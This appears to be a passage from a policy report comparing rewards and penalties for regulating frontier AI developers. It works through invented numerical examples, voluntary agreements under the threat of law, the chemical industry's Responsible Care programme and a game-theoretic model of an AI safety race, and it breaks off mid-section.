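The Treasury and ARI agree on this point. Under ARI's 2026 blueprint, a developer that passed a government examination would get neither immunity nor a presumption in its favour in court. ARI would consider limited protection only for independent auditors, to help start a market for their services, and would reduce it once the public came to depend on their work.

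## Economic theory: who accepts a reward and who must obey a rule

A developer that is free to refuse a reward will accept it only if it is worth at least as much as what the developer gives up. Let *c* be the cost of a safety measure, minus whatever the developer expects to save by having fewer accidents, and let *d* be the value of the lead that it loses to rivals. The developer accepts a reward *R* if

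$$R \ge c + d$$

Economists call this the participation condition. For the $10 million measure in the first section, *c* + *d* comes to $19 million. The condition leaves out the harm that the measure would spare everyone else. A firm that could cause a catastrophe will therefore accept the same $19 million as a firm that could cause only a nuisance, if the measure costs them both that much.

### One reward for three firms

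Suppose that three invented firms can each take a measure that would remove all of the harm expected from their models.

| Firm | *c* + *d*, $ million | Expected harm without the measure, $ million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Laggard | 50 | 100 |
| Challenger | 200 | 500 |
| Leader | 2,000 | 10,000 |

All three measures are worth taking, since each prevents at least twice as much harm as it costs. If the government offers every firm $250 million, the laggard and the challenger accept and the leader declines. The government spends $500 million, twice what the two firms needed, and 94 percent of the expected harm remains. For the leader to accept a uniform offer, the government must raise it to $2 billion per firm, or $6 billion in total.

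Spending even $6 billion to prevent $10.6 billion of harm would be worthwhile, so the example doesn't show that rewards are too expensive. But a modest scheme can enrol most of the industry and look successful while barely reducing the danger.

The government could cut the bill to $2.25 billion by paying each firm only what it needs. But *Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2017) points out that this requires the government to know each firm's costs. The leading firm's cost of losing its lead is especially hard to verify, because it is a forecast and the firm has a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

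The reward could instead be proportional to the expected harm removed. At 20 cents per dollar of expected harm removed, the leader would accept and receive $2 billion, while the other two would decline. This would leave only 6 percent of the harm and cost a third as much as the uniform reward. But it requires a reliable measure of how dangerous each model is, and it pays a firm more for having built a more dangerous one. *Taxes versus subsidies* (2012), the online version of a chapter from a 1988 textbook on environmental policy, compares polluters who ask for public money to a robber who wants his victims to pay for "his going straight".

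The three-firm result depends on the assumption that danger rises with the value of the lead. That seems plausible, because the most capable model is often both the one customers pay most for and the one that would be most useful to an attacker. Differences of opinion have a similar effect, because a developer convinced that its models are safe expects the measure to save it nothing and so wants a larger reward than a worried developer would.

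But the assumption could be wrong. A laggard with few customers has little to lose by slowing down, and if its security is careless, it might be the most dangerous firm. If the laggard and the leader swapped expected harms, the $250 million reward would prevent 99 percent of the total expected harm. If all three firms were equally dangerous, it would prevent two-thirds.

Two-thirds may be a good result for ordinary harms but a poor one for a catastrophe. In *The Instruments for Environmental Policy*, Oates and Baumol (1975) thought that a 70 or 80 percent fall in traffic might well be enough if the public were asked to stop driving during a smog emergency. But they warned against relying on volunteers in a wartime blackout, when "a single unshielded light can endanger everyone". These appeals offered no payment, but any reward that a firm can refuse has the same weakness.

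### What a penalty can do, and where it fails

A firm cannot escape a penalty by declining it. If *p* is the probability that the government detects a breach and *F* is the penalty, a firm that cares only about money obeys when

$$p \cdot F \ge c + d$$

If detection is certain, a $2 billion fine is enough to make the laggard, the challenger and the leader all comply. The firms bear the $2.25 billion cost of the measures. The government pays for inspections and collects no fines, because nobody breaks the rule.

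Detection is rarely certain, though. If inspectors catch one breach in ten, the fine must be $20 billion to have the same effect on the leader. Mistakes weaken the incentive further. Suppose that an inspector wrongly fails a compliant firm with probability *ε*₁ and wrongly passes a non-compliant one with probability *ε*₂. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest show that the condition becomes

$$p\,(1-\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)\,F \ge c+d$$

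A safety test that is wrong 20 percent of the time in each direction removes 40 percent of the incentive under either a mandate or a reward, so inaccurate tests are not a reason to prefer one over the other.

The government also cannot take more than a firm has. Suppose that each of the three firms owns $5 billion and that inspectors still catch one breach in ten. A firm that breaks the rule can then expect to lose at most $500 million. The laggard and the challenger obey, but the leader breaks the rule. As with the $250 million reward, 94 percent of the harm remains, though the Treasury saves $500 million. Google could pay a $20 billion fine, whereas a young company with large debts might not survive a much smaller one.

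This problem is worst for penalties that depend on the damage. If an accident does $1 trillion of harm, a firm with $5 billion can pay for only half a percent of it, and any harm beyond the point of bankruptcy costs the firm nothing more. Safety duties have a considerable advantage over lawsuits here, because a fine for skipping a required measure only has to outweigh *c* + *d*, however large the harm, and the government can impose it before anything has gone wrong. A government can also forbid a firm to sell the model, which hurts even a firm with no savings.

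When fines reach this ceiling, rewards can make up some of the difference. A firm that faces both complies when *R* + *pF* is at least *c* + *d*. If the leader expects to lose $500 million by breaking the rule, a reward of $1.5 billion is enough to make it comply. The uniform scheme then still costs $4.5 billion, compared with $6 billion without the fine.

### Why a reward costs more than a threat

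A government pays a reward each time a firm complies but imposes a penalty only when a firm does not, so as compliance rises, it spends more on rewards and imposes fewer penalties. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest suggest a rule of thumb for when a reward and a penalty cost the same to apply and inspectors make no mistakes. Rewards are preferable if fewer than half of the people concerned will comply, and penalties are preferable otherwise. This rule favours penalties for a safety measure that every frontier developer ought to take.

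A penalty that is not imposed on one firm can also be used to threaten the next. *Carrots, sticks, and the multiplication effect* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2010) explains that the same punishment can support one threat after another as long as people keep obeying, while a reward is used up each time someone complies. Their later chapter gives an extreme example, in which a dictator with a single bullet enslaves the world by threatening one person at a time. Similarly, a regulator with enough lawyers for only one big case could get several developers to comply.

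This strategy works only if the targets know who is next and cannot act together. A large population would find it hard to coordinate, but the heads of a few frontier laboratories can easily contact one another. If they all broke a rule in the same week, a regulator with the resources for only one case would have to let most of them go. The multiplication effect is therefore probably weaker in frontier AI than in ordinary law enforcement, and a regulator would need the resources to pursue several rich companies at once.

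De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2009), in *Carrots versus sticks*, also argue that penalties are more dangerous than rewards in the hands of a bad ruler, who can use them to impose rules that do more harm than good. If a government offers to pay for a pointless safety measure, it has to find the money, and any firm that still thinks it a bad deal can refuse. If the government requires the measure instead, it can leave firms to pay, and the waste never appears in its budget. This matters for AI because even supporters of regulation disagree about which measures work.

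De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2013), in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, identify two situations in which rewards can be the better choice. One is when the government does not know what it can reasonably demand. Most people can't compose good music, so legal systems offer copyright to those who can instead of ordering everyone to compose. Similarly, a government can offer a prize for inventing a reliable way to detect deception in an AI model, but could hardly fine a company for failing to invent one. It could reasonably require frontier developers, however, to run a known test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, because any of them can do it.

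The other situation is when the government needs a great deal from a few people, such as the families whose land lies in the path of a new highway. Without compensation, they would lose their land for a road that benefits everyone. Similarly, if a government asked only the leading developer to delay a model for six months, the developer might have a fair claim to payment. But its claim would be weaker than the families' because the model may endanger people, whereas their land does not.

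Rewards also encourage firms to share information. A developer that wants a tax credit will bring its test records to the government, while one that fears a fine would rather keep them private. The government still needs auditors to check the submitted records, because a developer seeking the credit may embellish them.

### Rewards can attract the wrong firms

Paying an industry to do less harm can make the industry bigger. Oates and Baumol compared a tax on pollution with a subsidy for avoiding it. Both give a factory the same reason to cut its emissions, but the tax lowers its profits and the subsidy raises them. In a competitive industry, the subsidy leads in the long run to more firms, more output and lower prices than the tax does. Oates and Baumol thought it plausible that total emissions would be higher under the subsidy than with no policy.

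Kohn's *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions* explains the mechanism for a simple case in which each unit of output causes a fixed amount of pollution. The subsidy at first leads each firm to produce less. But it also lowers each firm's average costs, and the resulting profits attract new firms until competition eliminates those profits. By then the price has fallen, customers buy more, and the larger number of firms pollutes more in total than the original firms did.

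Suppose that ten AI developers each cause $100 million of expected harm and that a reward leads each one to halve it. If no new firms enter, the total falls from $1 billion to $500 million. If the reward eventually attracts 11 more developers that each cause $50 million of expected harm, the total rises to $1.05 billion.

A tax credit is unlikely to double the number of frontier developers. Kohn describes simulations by the economist Stuart Mestelman in which total emissions fell because new firms drove up the price of scarce managers. The scarcity of advanced chips and experienced researchers could have the same effect in AI. The more realistic danger is that a large public contract keeps open a careless laboratory that would otherwise have closed.

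Penalties discourage entry instead, and they can drive out careful firms along with careless ones. Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov (2020), in *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions*, consider a regulator who inspects every firm but reaches the wrong conclusion a quarter of the time. Some firms earn 1.5 units of money from being in the business and others earn only 0.5, before the cost of complying, which varies evenly between 0 and 1. For 100 firms, 20 of which have the more profitable business, their assumptions give these results:

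| Policy | Firms that comply | Firms that violate | Firms that stay out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Penalty of 1 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Penalty of 2 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Reward of 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Doubling the penalty ends the violations but also reduces the number of compliant firms, because the less profitable ones can no longer afford the risk of a wrongful fine and leave. Replacing the penalty of 1 with a reward brings in the 60 firms that had stayed out, but 40 of them violate the rule and hope that the regulator will pay them by mistake.

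If one violation could be catastrophic, the higher penalty is clearly the best of the three policies. It would also halve the industry, from 40 firms to the 20 most profitable. Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov conclude that rewards and penalties are substitutes when a firm is deciding whether to comply, but complements when it is deciding whether to take part. A reward for compliance could bring back careful firms that would otherwise leave for fear of wrongful fines, and a penalty would keep out firms hoping to be rewarded by mistake.

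Oates and Baumol preferred taxes to subsidies, but thought that a subsidy might be better than a fixed legal limit if a limit was the only other policy that could pass. A factory allowed to emit ten tons has no reason to cut its emissions to nine, even if doing so would cost almost nothing, whereas a subsidy would pay it to cut that ton. Where pollution became much more dangerous beyond a certain point, they favoured a firm limit together with a tax that encouraged factories to stay well below it. An AI policy along the same lines might require every frontier developer to run a minimum set of tests and use rewards or charges to encourage further work.

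### When the developer thinks the risk is small

Economists often recommend taxing a harmful activity by the amount of harm it does, so that the firm takes the public's losses into account. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show why such a tax can fail for AI. In their model, a single developer may release a system to everyone, or first test it on a limited group and then decide whether to release or withdraw it. The harm falls on the whole population, and the developer is more optimistic about that harm than the public is.

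A tax equal to the harm done to others, charged after the harm occurs, would lead a developer to make the right choices if it agreed with the public about the risk. The tax can fail when the developer sincerely believes the risk is lower. Suppose a release is worth $1 billion to the developer and the public sees a 1 percent chance of $200 billion in damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the system should stay off the market. But the developer puts the chance at 0.1 percent and expects to pay only $200 million in tax, so it releases the system.

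The government could charge the tax in advance, using its own estimate of the risk. A $2 billion charge would stop the release in this example, and in the model an up-front tax can settle the final decision correctly even when the government doesn't know what the developer believes. It cannot do the same for testing. An optimistic developer expects good news from a test, so it values the test too highly and exposes too many people to the system. The best number of testers is

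$$\mu = \kappa\left(\frac{\alpha\,\Lambda\,N}{\kappa}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

up to a maximum of *κ*, the number that guarantees an informative result. *N* is the population, *α* describes how strongly the chance of learning something depends on the size of the test, and *Λ* is the expected benefit of learning divided by the cost of exposing one more person.

With a population of 100 million, *κ* at 100,000, *α* at 0.5 and *Λ* at 0.001, the right number is 25,000. A developer whose optimism raises *Λ* by half would choose 56,250. The government would have to adjust the tax to each developer's private beliefs to correct this exactly. It can't ask developers what they believe, because the ideal tax is lower for pessimists, so every developer would pretend to be pessimistic.

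Guerreiro and colleagues recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first either allows full release or requires a test with a maximum number of users. It then looks at the results and either permits the release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. In their model, this produces the best outcome without anyone having to find out what the developer believes. It also works when the developer could not pay for the damage, because the regulator controls the release directly.

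The paper mainly compares approval with taxes and covers rewards only briefly. According to a footnote, however, a large enough subsidy could persuade every type of developer to choose the right test size, so in principle a reward could replace the first stage. The subsidy would have to satisfy even the most optimistic developer, so the participation condition applies again. The model also counts a payment from taxpayers to a developer as a transfer with no social cost, which makes a large subsidy look more attractive than it would to a finance ministry.

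The case for approval depends on some other favourable assumptions. The economic model has only one developer, so nobody loses a race while waiting for permission. The developer can also fully reverse a release in this model, which is impossible in practice once people have downloaded an AI model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The public's estimate of the risk is the standard for every decision, so if the developers are right and the public is too frightened, the regulator will hold back useful systems. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that dominant firms may capture the regulator, and that testing on a global scale would need large public spending on computers and expertise.

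### Who remains out of reach

The leader in the three-firm example is a domestic company that declines the reward because it is too small. Some real companies have refused even to sign the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI. A mandate has its clearest advantage over a reward when a domestic company refuses, because the company has offices, staff and customers in the country, and the government can inspect it, fine it or stop it from selling.

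A foreign laboratory is harder to reach. An American tax credit is worth nothing to a company that owes no American tax, unless the government sends cash abroad. An American mandate can cover what the laboratory sells in the United States, and perhaps its use of American cloud services, but it cannot easily control what the laboratory trains on its own machines. Guerreiro and colleagues, whose model has only one country, say that cross-border harms need international cooperation.

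A tax credit will not stop people who want to cause harm, such as a criminal who uses a stolen or freely available model to write malicious software, and a safety duty will deter them only if they expect to be caught. Rewards and mandates can still help by changing what developers do, for example by getting them to protect their models against theft and monitor for misuse. A mandate can require this of every domestic developer, while a reward affects only those that accept it, and criminals will look for developers that did not.

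Arbel would use the tax credit for buyers to influence foreign laboratories. He concedes that American regulation has limited direct effects on developers abroad, but argues that they would respond to a discount for certified products because they want American customers. He points to Korean appliance makers, Japanese carmakers and Chinese solar-panel producers, which he says redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency benefits.

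The mechanism is sound, but the precedent doesn't show what a credit does on its own. Arbel himself refers to energy-efficiency "standards" as well as tax advantages, and the United States sets compulsory minimum standards for many appliances. A Korean company that redesigned its refrigerators may have done so for the discount, or because it had to meet those standards to keep selling them there.

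The participation condition also applies to foreign suppliers. A foreign laboratory that sells $300 million of AI services a year to American customers would gain $30 million a year from certification if it could raise its prices by the full value of a 10 percent credit. That might pay for some extra testing, but it would not persuade the laboratory to give up a lead worth $200 million a year. The credit might not persuade customers to choose certified models either. If a certified American model costs $10 for a given amount of work and an uncertified foreign one costs $2, the credit only cuts the American price to $9. A laboratory that gives its model away has no sales for the credit to apply to, although companies that charge for running the model might claim it.

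A ban on selling uncertified models in the United States would put the whole $300 million at risk instead of $30 million. The ban and the credit would apply to the same suppliers and depend on the same certificate. The credit's advantage is that it would give customers a reason to ask for the certificate, whereas a ban would require the government to track down illegal sales and downloads. Neither policy would affect a model that a foreign laboratory trains and uses only in its own country.

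## Voluntary action under the threat of law: models and field tests

A law can affect companies before it passes. A developer that expects Congress to require safety tests may start running some now, hoping that Congress will then decide not to require them. Economists modelled this behaviour for polluting factories in the 1990s, when governments were increasingly signing voluntary agreements with industry instead of regulating it.

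### The price of avoiding a law

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, describe a regulator bargaining with a single polluting firm. If the two sides fail to agree, a law follows with probability *p*. The firm therefore accepts a voluntary measure if

$$C_V(a) \le p \cdot C_L$$

where *C_V*(*a*) is the cost of volunteering a level *a* of protection and *C_L* is the cost of obeying the law. An agreement can save money for both sides. According to Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, the firm has more freedom in how it meets the target, and the government may spend less on administration.

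This simplified version uses invented numbers. A developer can volunteer a safety level *a* at a cost of *a*² million dollars, so each step costs more than the last. The law would require level 10 and would cost $120 million to obey, compared with $100 million to reach that level voluntarily. If the law has probability *p* of passing, the developer will volunteer a level up to the square root of 120*p*, and the government must pay it 100 − 120*p* million dollars to get level 10.

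| Chance of the law | Expected cost of the law, $ million | Highest level the developer will volunteer | Subsidy needed for level 10, $ million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 10% | 12 | 3.5 | 88 |
| 50% | 60 | 7.7 | 40 |
| 5 in 6 | 100 | 10 | 0 |

In this model, rewards work without the threat of a law but cost much more. Each ten-percentage-point drop in the chance of a law adds $12 million to the cost of full safety. Federal attempts to block state AI laws therefore make any reward scheme more expensive. September's White House accord hints that its terms might later become law, and this makes a reward scheme cheaper if developers believe it.

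The reward is also most useful when there is no threat. Suppose that each level of safety is worth $20 million to the public. With a 50 percent chance of the law, the $40 million subsidy raises safety from 7.7 to 10, an improvement that is worth $45 million but costs $40 million to produce. The public gains only $5 million, and loses even that if each dollar of tax raised wastes more than 13 cents, for example by discouraging investment. With no threat, the developer would do nothing without a subsidy, so a $100 million subsidy produces a net gain of $100 million before counting the waste from taxation. A government that has given up on legislation therefore has a good reason to pay for safety, although it will have to cover the full cost.

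### Bargaining and information

The levels in the table are the most the developer would accept, and the government gets them only if it can make the final offer. If the developer makes the final offer instead, the government has to compare it with waiting for the law. The law would bring a net benefit of $80 million ($200 million of safety at a cost of $120 million), so a 50 percent chance of it is worth $40 million. A voluntary level of 2.3 is worth about the same, so the developer needs to offer no more than that. The same threat can produce anything from 2.3 to 7.7, depending on who bargains better. A government that cared only about the level of safety would hold out for at least 5, the average it could expect from waiting.

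Both sides also have to know the costs and agree on the chance of a law. If the government puts the chance at 50 percent and demands a level of 7.7, but the developer trusts its lobbyists and puts it at 20 percent, the developer will go no higher than 4.9 and the talks will fail. The government can learn little from such a refusal, because a developer with high costs and one that doubts the threat behave the same way.

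Both sides must also keep to the deal. A developer has less reason to volunteer if Congress may legislate anyway, and less reason to keep its commitments if it thinks signing has permanently removed the threat of legislation. A president cannot promise that Congress will hold off, or that it will act if the developer breaks its word, because a president cannot bind a future Congress.

For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that volunteering is cheaper than obeying a law. A developer that volunteers alone falls behind its rivals, whereas a law would slow its domestic rivals as well. Suppose that falling behind costs the lone volunteer a further $50 million, whatever the level. With a 50 percent chance of the law, the developer would then spend only $10 million on the voluntary measures themselves before preferring to risk Congress passing the law, and the voluntary level drops from 7.7 to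 3.2. With a 40 percent chance, it volunteers nothing. Complying with a law requiring level 10 would also cost it less than reaching level 10 alone, which is one reason a company might sincerely ask for regulation while doing less than the regulation would require.

### Agreements among several firms

Laws usually cover a whole industry, so each firm has a reason to let the others do the work of preventing one. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, model firms that face an emissions tax unless they meet a joint target. They find that some firms still have an incentive to take part.

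Suppose that five identical developers can prevent a law by reaching a combined safety level of 30, and that each expects the law to cost it $60 million. Four of them can reach the target at 7.5 each, for about $56 million apiece, which is slightly cheaper than facing the law. If one of the four dropped out, the other three would have to reach 10 each, at $100 million apiece, and they would give up. Each of the four knows this, so all four stay in, and the fifth developer avoids the law without spending anything.

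If the fifth developer is also the most dangerous, this is worse than an ordinary refusal of a reward. An ordinary refusal leaves the developer's situation unchanged, but here the other four's voluntary action has prevented a law that would have covered the fifth.

### Volunteering just enough

The model so far treats the chance of a law as fixed, but companies can reduce it. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argue that firms sometimes act voluntarily for this reason. In their model, consumers who want regulation have to pay to organise and lobby for it. A firm can improve its behaviour enough that the campaign is no longer worth paying for.

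With the invented numbers above, a law requiring level 10 would bring the public $200 million in safety. If a campaign certain to win that law cost $60 million, the public would gain a net $140 million. A developer that already provides level 7 gives the public the same $140 million for free, so nobody campaigns, and the developer spends $49 million instead of $120 million. If the campaign cost $120 million, level 4 would be enough to prevent it, and the developer would spend only $16 million.

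This leaves the public no worse off than if it had won the campaign, and nobody wastes money on lobbying. But this holds only if the public can see what it is getting. If a developer could pass off level 3 as level 7, it would avoid the law for $9 million. This seems a serious risk for AI, because voters can't inspect a model's safeguards. A developer can also drop a voluntary measure once public attention has moved on, and campaigners would then have to pay to organise again.

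Maxwell and colleagues also looked for the effect in data on toxic chemicals. They treated growth in conservation group membership as a sign that the threat of regulation was rising, and found that it led firms to reduce their releases. This is evidence that companies respond to political pressure before a law exists. It is less clear that they were responding to the prospect of a law in particular, since conservation groups can also embarrass a company in front of its customers and neighbours.

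Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that governments may turn to weak voluntary schemes because political opposition has already made a tax impossible. The schemes he considers offer firms modest technical help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. If he is right, cancelling such a scheme would not bring the tax back. From outside, it is hard to tell this case from one in which industry used a voluntary scheme to avoid a stronger law, and both explanations could be partly true of American AI policy since 2025.

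### Persuasion first, sanctions in reserve

Governments can choose how hard to enforce a law. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators begin with persuasion and become tougher only with companies that do not respond. They arranged the available measures in a pyramid, with advice and discussion at the bottom, where most cases should end. A company that keeps resisting gets a warning, then a fine, then criminal charges, and finally loses its licence. If it starts to cooperate, the regulator goes back to persuasion.

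Ayres and Braithwaite had practical reasons for starting with persuasion. Many companies want to obey the law, and an inspector who treats them as criminals may teach them to hide their problems. Persuasion also takes fewer resources, which leaves regulators more time for the worst offenders. But it works largely because tougher penalties can follow, since a company listens more carefully to friendly advice from someone who could eventually close the business. To keep regulators from growing too close to the companies they oversee, Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted public-interest groups to have access to the same information as the regulator.

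Critics of the approach point out that the regulator has to know which companies are cooperating. A company that is good at meetings and paperwork could stay at the bottom of the pyramid for years while doing little about safety. Lawyers also worry about fairness, because two companies that break the same rule may receive different penalties if one has a better attitude.

The regulator also needs penalties it would be willing to use. If its only options are to send a letter or shut down a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the company can safely ignore the letter. A government that relies on a developer's models for defence would be especially reluctant to shut that developer down.

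The most important objection for AI is that escalation takes time. A factory that spills a little too much solvent can receive a warning this year and a fine the next. But if a developer's first serious failure could kill thousands of people, or if it releases a dangerous model that others can copy, the damage may be done before the regulator can escalate. For dangers like these, it would make more sense to require approval or proof of testing before release, and to use persuasion for lesser matters such as how a company writes its reports.

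The small number of frontier developers makes the approach easier in one respect, because a regulator could get to know each of them well and deal with them repeatedly, as escalation requires. However, the federal pyramid for frontier safety now has almost nothing above its lowest level. The proposal to let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model would add a top level, but a usable system would also need fines and orders in the middle.

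### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry relied for years on persuasion with almost no enforcement. Its reputation declined sharply in the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 its main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

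King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, whose six codes contained over 100 management practices. The codes told companies to work on reducing waste, for example, but let them decide by how much. Members assessed their own progress every year, and the chief executive signed the result. A board member of the industry association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

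King and Lenox tested the Responsible Care programme with data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Federal law required these plants to report their toxic emissions. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then estimated how much each plant should emit given its size and type of production. A plant that emitted more than this counted as dirty. They averaged the results for each company and compared members of the programme with non-members.

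Members were larger and better known than other chemical companies, as one would expect of firms with a reputation to protect. They also polluted more than companies of similar size in the same business. Joining may have helped them deflect criticism.

After 1990, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 units a year, about a ninth of the standard deviation in yearly improvement across companies. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, the estimated gap grew to 0.070 but was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The sample had 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed members up relative to others than that it slowed them down.

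The researchers also compared the years before and after the programme began. Non-members' total emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster after 1990 than before, while members' fell only about 2 points faster. For individual plants, the figures were about 13 and 6 points, so members may have sped up somewhat, but still by less than the rest of the industry. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members' emissions would have seen a large fall and might well have called the programme a success.

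Other explanations are possible. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The programme may also have put pressure on non-members, which would have helped the environment without making members look better by comparison. Emissions are also a poor measure of other things the codes covered, such as preparing for emergencies.

This result need not contradict the threat model, even though these companies were under real political pressure, because the threat was to the industry as a whole. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers from a failure to self-regulate, not just the firm responsible. A company could therefore join, do little, and share in whatever goodwill the others earned. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*,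 had already identified such collective-action problems in Responsible Care.

The industry later toughened the programme. By 2002, it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside checks, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programmes discipline members through pressure from campaigning organisations or the threat of government regulation, and that they also need impartial checks on compliance.

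The lesson about unenforced promises probably applies to AI too, but the free-rider problem may be milder. In the 1980s most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have separate reputations, so each would suffer more from its own accidents. A few developers can also watch one another more easily than 160 manufacturers could. But chemical companies were not racing to build the same product first, and a month spent on safety may set an AI developer back more than it did a chemical company.

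Measurement is a bigger difference. King and Lenox could judge the programme only because a mandate required both members and non-members to report their emissions in the same way. No comparable reporting exists for the risks of AI models, and yearly figures cannot track a catastrophe that has not yet happened. Even with such data, there would be too few frontier developers for this kind of statistical comparison. A voluntary AI programme could therefore perform as badly as Responsible Care did without anyone being able to prove it.

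### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied a scheme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which, unlike Responsible Care, had its own inspectors. Since 1995 the agency has offered to reduce fines for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. It can waive the punitive part of a fine but may still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. The reward costs the Treasury only the lost fines, and it would be worth nothing to companies if they did not face fines.

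In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn when those that had promised to police themselves went on to improve their compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

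The finding about explicit threats seems to challenge the view that incentives need penalties behind them. Short and Toffel explain the finding by arguing that some companies police themselves because they think it is right, and that heavy-handed enforcement can undermine this motive. Threats could also lower the rate of follow-through just by bringing in reluctant companies. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 100 companies make a promise without a threat and 8 keep it. With a threat, 60 make the promise and 30 keep it. The rate of follow-through falls from 80 to 50 percent, but nearly four times as many companies keep the promise, so a lower rate among threatened companies does not mean that the threat failed. Segerson and Miceli's model leaves out the problem of follow-through because it treats every accepted agreement as kept.

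Close inspection helped but specific threats did not, which suggests that a regulator should constantly monitor the whole industry rather than single out companies to extract promises. This is fairly close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. Short and Toffel still conclude that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement", mainly because the companies that most need to change are the least likely to keep their promises.

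Every facility in the study already had to obey the Clean Air Act, so the promises came on top of a legal duty. The results give little support to a federal policy that asks AI developers to police themselves in place of such a duty. They are more relevant to California and New York, which could offer lower fines to developers that report their own breaches of the new state laws. There are so few frontier developers that a state could inspect all of them closely if it could hire inspectors able to judge what they found. Predicting which promises to trust would be harder, because frontier developers have only a short record under safety laws.

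## Models of AI races with rewards and penalties

Segerson and Miceli model a firm that bargains with a regulator and has no rivals. Frontier AI developers compete with each other, and the biggest drawback of being careful may be that a rival finishes first. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) modelled such a race and compared rewards with penalties in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. Most of their results follow from a few lines of algebra.

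### Safe and unsafe developers

Two firms race towards a technology worth a large prize *B* to whoever reaches it first. A safe firm moves one step per round and needs about *W* rounds. An unsafe firm skips safety precautions and moves *s* steps per round, where *s* > 1. Firms that arrive together split the prize. An unsafe firm runs a risk *p_r* of a disaster, in which it loses everything it has earned.

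Precautions also cost money, but very little compared with the prize. In the paper's numerical examples, the prize is worth 100 per round of a safe race and the precautions cost 1. The disadvantage of taking precautions is therefore almost entirely the lost time.

With a speed advantage of 1.5 and a disaster risk of 60 percent, a firm earns roughly this much per round:

| The firm's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
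|---|---:|---:|
| Safe | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 60 | 30 |

An unsafe firm that races a safe one wins in two-thirds of the usual time, which makes the prize worth 150 per round, but it avoids disaster only 40 percent of the time. It therefore earns 60 per round on average, more than the 50 it would earn by being safe. Two unsafe firms earn only 30 each, less than the 50 each would earn if both were safe.

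The model has 100 firms, which race in pairs and tend to copy firms that earn more rather than work out their best strategy. At the paper's main setting, a firm that compares itself with one earning 100 more has a 73 percent chance of copying it. Occasionally, a firm tries a strategy at random. In a large population, the strategy that earns more on average against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe spreads more easily. In the table, safe firms average 25 and unsafe firms 45, so unsafe development takes over.

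The same comparison works for any speed and risk. Two safe firms earn *B*/2*W* each and two unsafe firms earn (1 − *p_r*)*sB*/2*W* each, so the firms as a group prefer safety when *p_r* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe firm earns (1 − *p_r*)*sB*/*W* against a safe one, which gets almost nothing. Safety therefore spreads by imitation only if

$$\frac{B}{2W} > (1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{W}+\frac{sB}{2W}\right), \quad\text{or}\quad p_r > 1-\frac{1}{3s}$$

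Between the two thresholds lies what the authors call the dilemma zone:

$$1-\frac{1}{s} < p_r < 1-\frac{1}{3s}$$

For a speed advantage of 1.5, this is a risk between 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, skipping precautions is so dangerous that safe development spreads without help. Below 0.33, the firms earn more as a group by racing, and Han and colleagues count that as the better outcome.

Reciprocity supports cooperation in many repeated games, but it fails here. If a firm starts out safe and then copies its rival's previous move, an unsafe rival gains a small lead before the firm responds. The rival keeps that lead to the end and takes the whole prize.

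### When competitors punish and reward one another

The incentives in this model come from competitors, not governments. A safe firm can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. The safe firm can also speed up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Doing either slows the safe firm itself.

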